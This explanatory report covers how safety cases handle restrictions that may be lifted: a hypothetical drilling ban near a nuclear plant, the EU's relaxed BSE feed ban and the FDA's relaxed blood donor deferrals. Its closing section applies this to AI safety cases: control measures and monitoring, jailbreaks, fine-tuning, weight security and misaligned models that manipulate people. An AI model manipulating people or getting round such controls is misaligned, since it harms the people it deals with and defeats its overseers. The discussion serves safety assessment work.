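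Even a good pair of figures leaves out how likely the change is and how long the applicant would take to respond. In its guidance on uncertainty in risk models, the NRC accepts that it needs to understand how to deal with such omissions when it makes a decision. The applicant can help by adding the delay and the value of *L* at which the answer would change. For the invented plant, the entry in the safety case might read:

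> The risk is 1 in 10 million a year while the drilling ban is in force and 1 in 10,000 a year without it. After a repeal, we would need three months to make the plant safe. Allowing for that delay, the yearly risk stays below 1 in a million only if the chance of a repeal is less than about 3.6% a year.

Engineers can check the two risks, and a drill can test the three months. The auditor can see from the 3.6%, which is not a forecast, how sure it would have to be about Parliament before it accepted a three-month delay.

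## How an auditor reviews the case when the restriction changes

The three months in that entry start on the day of the repeal. Whether the neighbours are in more danger during that time depends on how soon somebody drills. The delay formula treats the risk as rising at once, which is about right for a flight ban, since an air force could use a new route the next morning. When a drilling ban is lifted, though, the plant stays as safe as it was until a company has got a licence and planning permission, brought in a rig and drilled the well.

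So the three positions differ on timing as well as credit. An auditor who ties the approval to the ban is relying on a review that finishes before the risk rises. An auditor who gives the ban no credit doubts that the review will finish in time, because people can fail to notice a repeal or to act on it. An auditor who gives the ban only limited credit would require the applicant to prove how much warning it will get and how fast it can respond.

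### How much warning there is

Suppose the first well comes nine months after a repeal, and the applicant needs three months to review its case and make the plant safe. If somebody notices the repeal within six months, the plant is ready before the drilling starts and the delay adds nothing to the risk. If nobody notices for a year, the plant runs for six months with wells nearby before it is made safe. In the delay formula, *d* should therefore be the response time, including the time it takes to notice the repeal, minus the warning time between the repeal and the first well.

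Nine months' warning may be optimistic. A company with a half-finished well from before the ban could restart work within days. For a new well, a plant operator might have little more than 16 weeks, the time planners near Hinkley Point would have had for deciding on an application. Ministers may also lift a ban with little warning, as they did with England's moratorium in 2022. An auditor can get better evidence by asking how many suspended wells lie inside the zone, who holds licences there and which permissions they still need.

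When the restriction is the applicant's own rule, the applicant chooses when to lift it, so the applicant can always do the review first.

### Noticing the change

The review starts when somebody gives notice of the change. Engineers then trace every claim that relied on the restriction and estimate the risk again. The applicant and the auditor agree on any interim limits, and finally the auditor confirms, amends or withdraws the approval.

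A ban can weaken without a repeal, for example if ministers grant exemptions or inspectors stop visiting, and this is easier to miss than an Act of Parliament. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 1999) describes a similar slow change on British trains. A buzzer sounds in the cab when a train passes a signal at danger, and the safety case assumes that the driver will react. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may start to cancel it by reflex. The assumption then no longer holds, although nobody has changed the train or the rules.

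An applicant can prepare for both kinds of change by setting reassessment triggers, which are events named in advance that oblige the applicant to revise the safety case or the auditor to review it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (CAP1801, 2021), a guide for regulators, lets the assessor check that the applicant will monitor its assumptions, has set thresholds beforehand and has decided what to do if the results are unacceptable.

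For the drilling ban, the threshold has to be very low. At the chance per well assumed earlier, one well every two years is enough to reach ONR's line for the design basis. The publication of a bill or the first licence application would be a better trigger than a rise in the number of wells or the first tremor, which would come too late.

### Following the challenge through the argument

Kelly and McDermid developed their method at the University of York after talking to safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. They found that engineers struggled to see the knock-on effects of a change, partly because many safety cases left assumptions unstated. Tracing those effects took "a significant amount of detective work".

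Their method needs a diagram with context boxes, like the one for the insulin pump, in which lines join each claim to whatever supports it. Engineers first find what a change has undermined (the damage phase) and then repair it (the recovery phase). When something in the outside world changes, an engineer finds the matching box and crosses it out to mark it as challenged. If it is a context box, the challenge spreads to every claim attached to it and everything beneath those claims. It also spreads upwards, from each challenged claim to the claim it supports.

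These rules deliberately flag too much. They identify what the change might affect, and an engineer then decides which flagged items it does affect. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for every "no impact" decision, so that a later reader can tell it from an oversight.

In the drilling example, the auditor crosses out the box containing the claim that the law forbids drilling within 20 kilometres. The table uses invented claims to show what a review might find.

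| Claim in the safety case | Dependence on the ban | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes caused by drilling are a negligible risk | Cites it | Fails and needs a new estimate |
| No gas explosion nearby could damage the plant | Relies on it without citing it | Needs a new estimate, since gas wells may now be close |
| The two cooling pumps will not fail together | Assumes that the ground rarely shakes | Engineers check whether repeated tremors could loosen both |
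| The plant withstands the natural earthquakes in its design basis | None | No impact, with the reason on record |
| The plant as a whole is adequately safe | Rests on all of the above | Open until engineers settle the others |

An auditor could easily miss the gas explosion. The ban kept gas wells away from the plant as well as preventing earthquakes, but whoever wrote that claim didn't mention the ban, so the diagram has no line from the ban to the claim. An auditor using this method can only follow connections that somebody has drawn. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge a related limit: one piece of evidence can depend on another in ways the diagram leaves out. The auditor should therefore also search the safety case for claims about the surrounding land and ask why each one is true.

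In the Civil Aviation Authority guide, the parts affected by a change include untouched equipment whose surroundings have moved outside the range for which engineers tested it. The pumps are an example. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) likewise warns that a change in a system's environment can invalidate evidence, and that the effect may not be obvious.

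A second, independent line of support can limit the damage when the first one fails. In Kelly and McDermid's worked example, a reactor's shutdown system must respond in under five seconds. An analysis of the software puts the slowest response at 2.7 seconds, and tests measure 2.4. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The analysis is no longer good evidence, but the tests still support the claim with more than two seconds to spare, so the engineers can correct the tool and rerun the analysis. They might even wait and make the repair together with others.

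Only the ban supports the claim about earthquakes from drilling. If the applicant also had a bounding case for those earthquakes, the claim would still have support after a repeal, provided the two supports were independent. A bounding case that relied on a rule requiring drillers to stop after a small tremor could fail if Parliament abolished that rule and the ban together.

Kelly and McDermid thought that tracing changes through any non-trivial argument required software. But *Safety Case Maintenance*, a later review of the literature, reported that companies still traced changes by hand, which was expensive and led to mistakes. The review also found that the published methods flagged more items than a change affected. Flagging too many items is safer than flagging too few, but engineers with hundreds of false alarms to clear may start to write "no impact" without thinking.

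### Estimating the risk again and setting interim limits

The new estimate should use the number of wells that companies plan to drill. If they apply for two wells in the first year after a repeal, the risk is the same as for the two geothermal wells in the earlier example, which is far above the risk with the ban but only a fifth of the risk with ten wells. The applicant could plan for two wells and revise the estimate as more applications arrive.

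Meanwhile, the plant may need interim limits. Under Ministry of Defence (2026) policy, equipment operators must assess the risk when maintenance, training or crewing falls short, and add controls where necessary, such as limiting operations until they correct the shortfall. They must also consider the hazards of the repair work. An applicant whose safety case relied on a ban that has been lifted is in a similar position, because it needs a temporary substitute for the ban.

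The ministry calls such limits "caveats" when a project goes ahead with a gap in its safety information. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online guidance for equipment projects, requires the person responsible to consider how the people affected will learn of the caveats, how to enforce them, whether they create or worsen any hazard, and whether several caveats might interact badly.

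The last two questions are easy to neglect in a hurry. Suppose a new limit requires the plant's operator to move half the spent fuel out of its cooling pond, so that an earthquake could release less. Staff would have to lift heavy casks by crane for several months, just as tremors become more likely. If another limit forbids lifting after any tremor, a crew might have to leave a cask half-moved. Each limit is sensible on its own, but together they could be more dangerous than leaving the fuel in the pond for a few weeks.

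An interim limit is also a restriction, and the operator will want to lift it as soon as possible. ASEMS recommends planning the removal of caveats carefully and putting it through reviews and the normal approval process. The operator should therefore have to show that the permanent protection works before it lifts the limit, even if the scheduled date has arrived.

### Accepting, amending or withdrawing the approval

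Kelly and McDermid suggest repairing a damaged argument by relaxing the requirement, narrowing the context in which the claim holds, or finding more evidence. In the drilling example, more evidence might be a study showing that the plant withstands any earthquake the new wells could cause. Narrowing the context might mean approving the plant only at reduced power, or only while it holds less fuel.

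Relaxing the requirement deserves the most suspicion. It may be justified if the old target was stricter than legally required. But an applicant that offers a good reason for a looser target just after missing the old one is doing what the NRC staff did at Skull Valley when they proposed loosening the limit.

A repair can also invalidate other claims in the safety case. If the operator stiffens the pump mountings against tremors, for example, engineers have to check whether the claims about pipe stress still hold. They trace the effects again, starting from the repair, until the argument is consistent. They then restore the failed claims in order, from the most general down.

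The applicant, not the auditor, is responsible for making these repairs. Under the Civil Aviation Authority guide, a regulator may challenge a safety case with its own expert knowledge or with information from elsewhere, but it does not add to the case or carry out missing tests. The assessor classes each concern as a "deficiency" if the case would be unacceptable without a correction, and otherwise as a "comment". If the applicant submits a revised case, the assessor must plan how to check whether it corrects the earlier deficiencies. This division of work keeps the applicant responsible, but a slow or unwilling applicant can prolong the review. An auditor should therefore not let an unsafe plant keep running just because the paperwork is incomplete.

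The auditor can accept the case without changes if the new estimate still meets the original target, or accept an amended case with new limits. If neither is possible, it should withdraw the approval. Under ASEMS, counter-evidence may also be serious enough for a project to take equipment out of service. Withdrawal protects people only if the applicant can then remove the danger quickly, which was difficult at the two American waste sites.

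### What British rules require

British rules differ over what starts a review and what may happen in the meantime. Regulation 80 of *The Space Industry Regulations 2021*, which govern launches from the UK, requires the spaceflight operator to review its safety case, and revise it where necessary, before making certain changes to its procedures, vehicle or activities. The table compares this rule with CAP1801, the defence guidance and Condition 15 of the nuclear site licence.

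| Rule or guide | What starts a review | Who must act | Whether operation may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAP1801 | A change to the service or its environment | The service provider makes a change safety case; the regulator reviews the riskier ones | The existing service may; a change under review must wait for approval |
| ASEMS guidance | A change or new evidence that undermines the basis of the case | The project member with delegated responsibility for safety | Yes, with caveats if necessary, unless the problem is serious enough for withdrawal |
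| Regulation 80 | A planned change by the operator | The spaceflight operator | Existing operations may; the change must wait for the review |
| Licence Condition 15 | The date of the next periodic review | The nuclear site operator | Yes; the condition does not itself require a stop |

CAP1801 comes closest to covering a repeal. It requires a service provider to prepare a change safety case when its environment changes, even though the provider does not control that environment, and it includes the regulatory environment. The assessor should also look for uncertainty about the activities of outside bodies, such as construction projects. The guide's strongest protection is the rule that nobody changes the system until a valid safety case exists. That rule works when an airport replaces its radar, but Parliament will not delay a repeal until a plant operator finishes its analysis.

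The review also depends heavily on how the applicant classifies the change. Under the Civil Aviation Authority's *Change management and change notification process*, some changes need approval in advance, some may need it, some need only notification, and some need neither. An operator that considers only its own equipment could easily put the lifting of an externally imposed ban in the last group.

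The triggers in the opening paragraph of regulation 80 are changes that the operator makes itself, much like those covered by the 10 CFR 63.44 tests at Yucca Mountain. If a launch company decides to relax its own wind limit, for example, the review comes before the change. But if its risk estimate relies on a ban on shipping beneath the flight path, and the maritime authority reopens the area, these triggers would not obviously apply, because the company has changed nothing.

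Under regulation 81 of *The Space Industry Regulations 2021*, an operator that revises its safety case must send the regulator the new version without delay, along with the tests or analysis that support the revision. An operator that reviews the case and decides not to revise it must also tell the regulator in writing, so the regulator can question a decision it would otherwise not know about.

The ASEMS triggers are broader and would probably cover a repeal, because they include changes to the operating environment and new activities connected with the system. Broad triggers rely on somebody recognising that a change matters. The 1994 railway safety case regulations, which Kelly and McDermid quote, were broader still, requiring operators to revise a case "whenever it is appropriate", which covers any change but gives an auditor little to enforce.

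### Why periodic review can miss a repeal

Under Condition 15, a nuclear operator might review its whole safety case every ten years. If Parliament repeals the drilling ban during that period, the next review is on average five years away. Without the ban, a neighbour's chance of being killed over those five years is about 1 in 2,000. An operator that learns about repeals only from its periodic reviews would keep running the plant after the ban ends, as in the earlier calculation.

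A periodic review can also miss the lifting of a restriction if the government restores it before the next review, as with England's fracking moratorium. A reviewer who checked only that the ban was still in place would not learn how quickly it could be lifted. The review should therefore cover what has happened to the restriction since the last review, including attempts to end it.

Periodic reviews are still worth having, because a trigger works only for events that somebody anticipated. A reviewer who rereads the whole case may notice geothermal wells that the ban never covered, or several small changes that matter only in combination. However, periodic reviews cannot replace monitoring the ban itself. Condition 23, which requires an adequate safety case, arguably obliges the operator to act as soon as a repeal makes its case inadequate, but somebody at the plant has to hear of the repeal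 and realise that the safety case relies on the ban.

### The lesson of the Nimrod

ONR's current guide for inspectors uses the loss of the Nimrod to warn against safety cases that exist only as paperwork. The operators at the aircraft's home base did not know it had a safety case, so they could not have known what it assumed or reported that an assumption had failed.

More than a decade later, the Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) warned that loose and inconsistent use of the term "safety case" could lead to "confused, incoherent and ineffective safety management". It also found that safety cases were often still managed around the equipment, under the team that buys and supports it. That team is poorly placed to notice when a restriction ends, because the equipment stays the same and somebody in operations or planning is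 likely to hear first.

ASEMS advises people to challenge a safety case throughout the life of the system "in an attempt to refute" its evidence and arguments. An auditor could do this for a restriction by asking the operator to imagine that Parliament has repealed the drilling ban and to list every affected claim by the end of the week. The auditor would then compare the list with one made by its own inspectors. If the operator lists the claims about earthquakes but misses those about the gas explosion, both sides learn about the gap while the ban is still in force.

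### Questions for an auditor

- **Who will notice that the restriction has changed, and how soon?** Operators at the Nimrod's own base were in no position to.
- **Does every claim that relies on the restriction cite it?** Kelly and McDermid found that many safety cases left their assumptions unstated.
- **Which events will start a review before the next periodic one?** Under Condition 15 alone, a repeal could go unexamined for years.
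- **Can the applicant make the system safe before the forbidden activity begins?** CAP1801 makes a provider wait for approval of its own changes, but a third party does not have to wait.
- **If the applicant decides to change nothing, has it told the auditor in writing?** Regulation 81 requires this of spaceflight operators.
- **Do the interim limits create new hazards, and what must the applicant prove before it removes them?** ASEMS asks for a check on the hazards and a planned, approved removal.

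## Two bans that were relaxed: animal feed and blood donation

Changes in risk after a ban ends are easiest to study in public health, where authorities count infections. In 2021 the European Union relaxed a ban on animal protein in livestock feed that it had imposed to control BSE (mad cow disease). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took three steps between 2015 and 2023 to relax its ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men.

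Public authorities made both decisions using their own risk assessments, not an applicant's safety case. The authority that lifted each ban also chose what would replace it, whereas a nuclear operator has no such choice when Parliament repeals a drilling ban. The two cases therefore can't settle how much credit an applicant should get for a restriction, but they show how a risk estimate made in advance compares with the later record, and how much an authority can learn by lifting a ban in stages.

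### How the feed ban reduced BSE

BSE is a fatal brain disease of cattle. It spread when renderers turned the remains of infected cattle into protein meal and farmers fed the meal to other cattle. According to *Updated quantitative risk assessment (QRA) of the BSE risk* (Ricci, Allende and colleagues, 2018), the EU banned mammalian protein in feed for cattle, sheep and goats in July 1994. In January 2001 it extended the ban, with a few exceptions, to all processed animal protein in feed for all farmed animals.

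Nobody had found BSE in pigs or poultry under natural conditions, but the wider ban also guarded against accidental contamination. If a mill makes pig feed from cattle remains, some of the material can end up in the next batch of cattle feed.

In 2009 the EU detected 49 cases of classical BSE, the form linked to feed. It detected one in 2016 and none in 2017. The feed ban contributed to this decline, as did a requirement that slaughterhouses remove the tissues most likely to carry the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord.

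### The European Food Safety Authority's estimate

Ricci and colleagues wrote their assessment for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food. They estimated how many infected cattle there were and how much infectivity remained in the tissues that renderers could still use. They then calculated the risk from the one route they considered significant, in which cattle protein contaminates pig or poultry protein and the mixture gets into cattle feed by mistake.

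They assumed that pig or poultry protein made up 0.1% of cattle feed, roughly the smallest amount that feed tests can detect, and that up to 5% of this protein really came from ruminants (cattle, sheep and goats). Multiplying the two gives

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005,

or 50 grams of ruminant protein in a tonne of cattle feed. They also assumed that rendering destroyed none of the infectivity.

The result was 0.05 infectious doses a year for all the cattle in the EU, with a 95% range from 0.00024 to 0.33. An animal that swallows one dose has a 50% chance of infection. If the chance of infection is proportional to the dose, 0.05 doses a year would cause about one new case in 40 years, and the top of the range would cause about one in six years. EFSA summarised the result as fewer than one expected new case a year. Its previous estimate, in *Scientific opinion on the revision of the quantitative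 risk assessment*, was four times higher, at 0.2 doses a year, with a range from 0.00009 to 1.3.

EFSA had stated that the earlier estimate depended on slaughterhouses continuing to remove the dangerous tissues and on the EU continuing to monitor cattle for the disease. It recommended a new assessment if these measures changed. The EU then took some tissues off the list, and most member states began to concentrate their monitoring on the animals most at risk. In October 2017 the European Commission asked for the update. EFSA's recommendation worked much like a reassessment trigger, although it did not oblige anyone to act.

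Ricci and colleagues also modelled a much worse case, in which the whole carcass of an infected cow enters the feed chain and rendering destroys none of the infectivity. In that case, the cow would infect up to four others. An infection can grow into an epidemic when each infected animal infects more than one other, so the low estimate depends heavily on what slaughterhouses and renderers do.

A second model examined the genetic test used on feed, which detects ruminant DNA but cannot tell whether it comes from banned protein or from a legal ingredient such as milk powder. To avoid false alarms, the EU's reference laboratory had looked at ignoring results below a set number of DNA copies. The model estimated that a cut-off of 100 copies would reduce detection of feed containing ruminant material by about 47%, and a cut-off of 300 by about 79%. Between 0.5% and 1.9% of samples were testing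 positive at the time. If relaxing the ban raised contamination to 5%, nearly four times as much contaminated feed would go undetected with a cut-off of 300.

### What the EU allowed again

The EU began with fish farms. It allowed pig and poultry protein in fish feed in 2013, a year after its laboratory validated the ruminant DNA test, and insect protein in 2017. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/1372* (2021) then allowed:

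- pig protein in poultry feed, and poultry protein in pig feed;
- insect protein in both;
- gelatine and collagen from ruminants in feed for farmed animals that are not ruminants.

The central part of the ban stayed. Farmers still may not feed processed animal protein to cattle, sheep or goats, pig protein to pigs, or poultry protein to poultry. The regulation is also meant to keep the materials apart. For example, a lorry that has carried loose pig protein may carry pig feed only after it has been cleaned using a documented procedure that the authorities have approved.

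The Commission wanted to reduce Europe's dependence on imported protein. It also pointed out that food companies were disposing of about 100,000 tonnes of surplus food a year because it contained ruminant gelatine or collagen. It had strong scientific support on those two ingredients, since EFSA had concluded in 2020 that they were more than 99% likely to cause no new BSE cases.

The change came slowly for the industry. In *Re-authorisation of non-ruminant Processed Animal Proteins (PAP) in non-ruminant feed* (2021), FEFAC, the European feed manufacturers' federation, describes it as the result of more than four years of discussion. The renderers' association welcomed the new markets in *A relaxation of feed ban is welcome* (2021). Much of the delay came from a condition EU ministers set in 2010, that laboratories first be able to distinguish protein from different species. The test for poultry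 protein was not ready until about 2018.

EFSA's own work contains the most specific reasons to think the change too risky. The Commission's preamble cites the fourfold fall in estimated infectivity but not the possible fourfold rise in undetected contamination. Only the second figure is meant to account for the effect of relaxing the ban. To limit contamination, the Commission required separation, sampling and analysis, which should help as long as the tests are sensitive enough.

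According to EFSA's *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE)*, a review in April 2026 found that case numbers remained extremely low but that the EU still needed targeted monitoring to detect any return of classical BSE. The low numbers are reassuring about the measures as a whole but less informative about the 2021 change, because cattle usually show symptoms only several years after infection.

### From a permanent ban on donors to twelve months

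American blood banks began refusing men who have sex with men in 1983, after patients caught AIDS from transfusions. They had no test for HIV until 1985. Under the rule, a man who had had sex with another man even once since 1977 could never give blood.

Blood tests gradually replaced much of the protection the ban had provided. The estimated chance of receiving infected blood was about 1 in 40,000 after the first tests were introduced, and it fell to about 1 in 1.6 million once blood banks could also test for the virus's genetic material. Even the newer tests miss an infection in roughly its first 10 to 13 days, known as the window period, but they easily detect one that dates from 1978.

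In December 2014 the FDA proposed to accept blood from men who had not had sex with another man for 12 months, and it adopted the rule a year later. It relied on how well blood tests performed, studies of American donors and experience abroad. Australia had introduced the same waiting period in 2000, and a later assessment found no evidence of increased risk there, according to *Perceived risk of HIV transmission by blood transfusion*.

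Some critics thought the proposal too cautious, since blood banks already test every donation. A gay journalist and former donor disagreed in Hawaii Public Radio's *New Blood Donation Rules Would Still Exclude Many Gay Men* (2014). He called the lifetime ban unscientific but accepted a one-year wait because tests miss early infections and laboratories make mistakes, even though the wait would have excluded him in most years.

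The FDA also set up the Transfusion Transmissible Infections Monitoring System to follow the results. ContagionLive's *First-Time Blood Donors* reports that new HIV infections among first-time donors ran at 2.85 per 100,000 person-years under the 12-month rule, with no statistically significant change from before. (A person-year is one person followed for one year.)

### Three months

In 2020 the FDA shortened the wait to three months, which is still much longer than the window period. The monitoring results supported the change. Its timing had more to do with supply, as donations had plummeted during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Popular Science's *FDA finalizes new rules on blood donation for gay and bisexual men*.

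*Current advances in 2025* (Saifee, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) summarises two analyses of what followed, one covering first-time donors and the other about 60% of the US blood supply.

| Measure | 12-month rule | 3-month rule |
|---|---|---|
| New HIV infections per 100,000 person-years, first-time donors | 2.82 | 1.88 |
| New HIV infections per 100,000 person-years, wider analysis | 2.22 | 1.03 |
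| Estimated window-period HIV risk, per million donations | 0.45 | 0.23 |

*HIV incidence in US first-time blood donors* (Belov, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) found no indication of increased risk under the shorter wait. This does not show that the shorter wait made blood safer, because the period also saw a pandemic and wider use of drugs that prevent HIV infection, and there was no comparison group of blood banks that kept the old rule.

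### Individual questions

In May 2023 the FDA dropped the separate rule for men who have sex with men. Under FDA's *Recommendations for Evaluating Donor Eligibility Using Individual Risk-Based Questions* (2023), blood banks ask every donor the same questions. Anyone who has had a new sexual partner or several partners in the past three months, and has had anal sex in that time, must wait to donate. People taking drugs to prevent HIV must also wait, because the drugs can delay detection of an infection.

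The FDA drew on the experience of countries such as the United Kingdom, which had made a similar change in 2021, and on ADVANCE, a study it had funded. Between December 2020 and November 2022, the researchers recruited sexually active men who have sex with men in eight US metropolitan areas, all aged 18 to 39 and interested in giving blood. 1,566 men answered questions about their sexual behaviour and gave blood samples, which the researchers tested for HIV and for a common drug used to prevent it.

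Four men had HIV, and none had caught it recently. Of the 1,562 HIV-negative men, 789 had taken no HIV prevention drugs in the past three months. About 66% of those men had had only one partner or no anal sex, so about a third of all the HIV-negative men would have passed the questions on prevention drugs and number of partners.

ADVANCE showed that simple questions can identify men with lower-risk behaviour. It was too small to show whether the questions would keep HIV out of the blood supply as well as a three-month wait did. Because there were no recent infections in the group, it also could not show that the men who passed were less likely to be in the window period. The FDA therefore relied partly on the tests and on other countries' records when it approved the last step.

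The results so far are good. AABB (2025), the professional association for blood banks, describes a comparison of 18.2 million donations at four large collectors, split almost equally between the 15 months before the change and the 15 months after. HIV and hepatitis B rates stayed stable overall. HIV rose slightly in some groups, including donors aged 25 to 54, and the presenter wanted those groups monitored further. Syphilis rose from 35.4 to 45.2 per 100,000 donations, which she considered consistent with the national trend.

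These figures count infections that the tests caught, and blood banks discard donations that test positive. The danger to patients comes from infections that the tests miss, which are too rare to compare directly. At 0.23 per million, nine million donations would contain about two missed infections, or about four if the new rule had doubled the risk.

### Objections to the blood donor rules

Some people thought the 2023 rule was still too strict. According to Axios' *FDA formally loosens blood donor restrictions on gay, bisexual men* (2023), GLAAD, an LGBTQ rights organisation, said that refusing people on prevention drugs added "unnecessary stigma". The FDA replied that the drugs can cause a false negative test. Ryan (2023), in *The FDA's new blood-screening policy includes more gays, but rejects more heterosexuals*, objected that the FDA would newly exclude some heterosexuals despite 30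 years of evidence that accepting them had been safe. In practice, the questions turned away few people. AABB (2024) reported that one large collector deferred 0.08% of women and 0.10% of men under the question about anal sex with new or multiple partners.

Others worried that looser rules would attract people who wanted a free HIV test after a risky encounter, when they might be in the window period. If that were happening, infected donors should have caught the virus more recently than before. Monitoring data in a separate AABB report (2025) showed that first-time donors with HIV had, on average, been infected for longer.

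Models give the cautious side some support. *Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations* (Mosselmans, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 of them. In one, moving from a three-month wait to no specific deferral raised the risk of an infected unit by 300%, but this was only 0.04 extra infected units per million donations. At seven million donations a year, that would be one extra unit every three or four years. The reviewers point out that a blood bank might find a 300% increase intolerable while society might accept it. Of the two kinds of test in the nuclear rules, one that forbids "more than a minimal increase", as at Yucca Mountain, would probably block the change, while a fixed limit on total risk might well permit it.

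The benefit the models predicted was also small, between 0.04% and 2.1% more donors or donations, so the argument for relaxing the ban rests largely on fairness. Mosselmans and colleagues also warn that none of the models covers syphilis, and that questioning donors is the main protection against new infections for which no test exists.

### How the two cases compare

| | Animal feed | Blood donation |
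|---|---|---|
| **Risk without the restriction** | Modelled | Modelled, then checked against infections in donors |
| **Stages** | Fish feed in 2013 and 2017, pig and poultry feed in 2021 | 12 months in 2015, three months in 2020, individual questions in 2023 |
| **Replacement** | Separate handling, feed tests and a narrower ban | The same questions for every donor, alongside existing tests |
| **Restoring the ban in time** | Doubtful, because cases appear years after infection | More likely, because tests reveal changes among donors quickly |

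Neither authority measured the risk without any restriction, and neither proposed removing the restriction entirely. The nearest estimate for blood comes from an American model of removing every question about risky behaviour, including those on drug injection and sex work. It predicted 49 more HIV-positive units a year, although Mosselmans and colleagues rate the evidence as very uncertain. Six older models all predicted more HIV-positive male donors than were later recorded in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. An estimate of *r*₁, the risk without a restriction, can therefore be too high as well as too low.

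Checking the feed model will take much longer. If it is right, about one new case should appear in 40 years. Even if the true rate were eight times higher, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing no cases in five years.

Lifting a ban in stages limits the harm if the estimate is wrong, and each stage can supply evidence for the next (AI developers sometimes widen access to a model gradually for the same reason). That evidence is useful only if any problems would show up before the next stage begins. Eight years passed between the first change to fish feed and the change for pigs and poultry, long enough for some infected cattle to fall ill. But success with fish feed is limited evidence about pig feed, which farmers are more likely to keep near cattle. The stages for blood donation were more alike, and tests on every donation gave results during each stage.

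The replacements are also restrictions that people can break. A lorry driver may skip the cleaning, and a donor may lie. *Pre‐exposure prophylaxis use in blood donors in England* reports that some donors with syphilis had been taking HIV prevention drugs without declaring it. An inspector can examine a separate production line, but a blood bank has few ways to check a donor's answers about their sex life.

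Blood banks can tighten their rules quickly, without waiting for a patient to be infected. In 2025 the FDA approved lenacapavir, an injection that protects against HIV for up to six months and can make early infections harder to detect. Saifee and colleagues report that by July that year, AABB had added the drug to the standard donor questionnaire, with a two-year wait after the last dose.

The EU could probably rewrite its feed rules quickly in an emergency, since the 2021 regulation took effect within three weeks of publication. But if it waited for a cow to fall ill before acting, contaminated feed might already have been circulating for years. A rise in contaminated feed samples would be a much earlier trigger for reassessment. Ricci and colleagues recommended an EU-wide system for reporting the results of feed-ban checks, which would make such a rise easier to spot.

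## Which restrictions AI developers' safety cases depend on

An AI developer sets most of its restrictions itself and can change them quickly, which makes it more like the FDA than a nuclear operator. It decides who may use its model, which requests its filters block and whether anyone else gets a copy. An auditor therefore should focus less on what Parliament will do and more on what the developer will do when a competitor releases a less restricted model.

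Several of these restrictions concern the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers. If the developer keeps the weights private, customers use the model through a website or an API (a connection that lets their software send requests to the developer's computers). The developer can then add safeguards, which are measures around the model that limit what users can get from it, such as filters or account checks. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, changes the weights.

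### Three arguments and what they rely on

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments by how capable the model is. The developer of a weak model can argue that it is unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. For a stronger model, the developer has to show that control measures prevent the harm. If the model becomes too capable for that, the developer must show that it can be trusted to behave well even though it could do great damage. (A fourth argument, for much more powerful systems, relies on the word of trusted AI advisers.)

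An inability argument appears to need no restrictions. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents one for cyberattacks, in which the developer claims that its model would not help attackers "even absent any safeguards". Testers list the ways an attacker might use the model, turn each into tasks they can score, and check that the model performs too poorly to be of real help. This resembles a bounding case because the worst situation is the model without safeguards.

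But a model can improve after the test, through fine-tuning or better software around it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case with a safety margin that allows for a year of improvements in prompting and software and for a stated amount of extra training, after which the developer needs a new case. If users can fine-tune the model without limit, they may exceed the margin without the developer noticing.

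The template also depends on the developer keeping the model's weights private. Testers cannot try attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer promises to watch for new kinds of attack after release and to respond if one appears, if necessary by withdrawing the model. The developer cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has published, because people will have copied them. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for publishing the weights may need more foresight.

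A control argument relies explicitly on restrictions. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues give the example of a model that could develop a weapon of mass destruction with unrestricted internet access but is stopped by monitoring systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise calls for explicit protective measures once a model has dangerous capabilities.

The conditions that a trustworthiness argument depends on are easier to overlook. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a framework for safety cases about models that manipulate people, describes the model as behaving reliably "under the deployment conditions specified in the safety case". The evidence comes from a particular version of the model in particular situations. Fine-tuning could undo the good behaviour, and wider access exposes the model to users who may together put far more effort than the testers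 did into making it misbehave.

The table shows where six common restrictions enter each argument.

| Restriction | The model cannot do the harm | Safeguards prevent it | The model can be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the weights | Needed if the developer must be able to withdraw the model | Essential, because filters run on the developer's computers | Needed, because others could retrain the model |
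| Users cannot fine-tune | Needed beyond the amount of training that testers tried | Usually needed | Needed, unless testers covered it |
| Filters | Not needed | Often the main safeguard | A backup |
| Limited access | Not needed | Keeps likely attackers out | Reduces the number of people looking for weaknesses |
| Usage rules | Not needed | Matter most for customers with weaker filters | Exclude uses that testers never tried |
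| No internet access | Not needed | Limits what the model can do by itself | Needed if testers never tried the model online |

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* predicts that inability and control arguments will both fail for sufficiently advanced systems, because both assume the model's abilities stay below some level. Restrictions therefore matter most when a model is already dangerous but nobody can yet show it is trustworthy.

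### Scope, and the rest of the model's life

Like ONR, Buhl and colleagues want each safety case to state its scope. The developer should describe the AI system, its safeguards and how people will access it, for example only through an API. The developer should also say which later changes, such as fine-tuning after release or wider access, the case already covers and which would need an updated case.

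The scope can include other limits, such as a two-year expiry date or an excluded use like medical diagnosis. It can also include assumptions, for instance that a safeguard resists jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse). An auditor should be wary of these assumptions, because writing one into the scope makes it visible but provides no evidence for it. A developer could write a logical case that assumes a model's filters are unbreakable without showing that they are.

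A safety case with a narrow scope is easier to defend, since nobody can assess every use of a general-purpose model that anyone may sign up for. But Buhl and colleagues point out that developers have a commercial interest in widening the scope, so they have a reason to relax restrictions from the start. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers track whether safeguards work as well in use as the case claimed, and name triggers for updating the case, such as a new jailbreak. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues would limit approval to a fixed "deployment window", require a reassessment before any extension, and let auditors revoke approval earlier if new evidence undermines the case.

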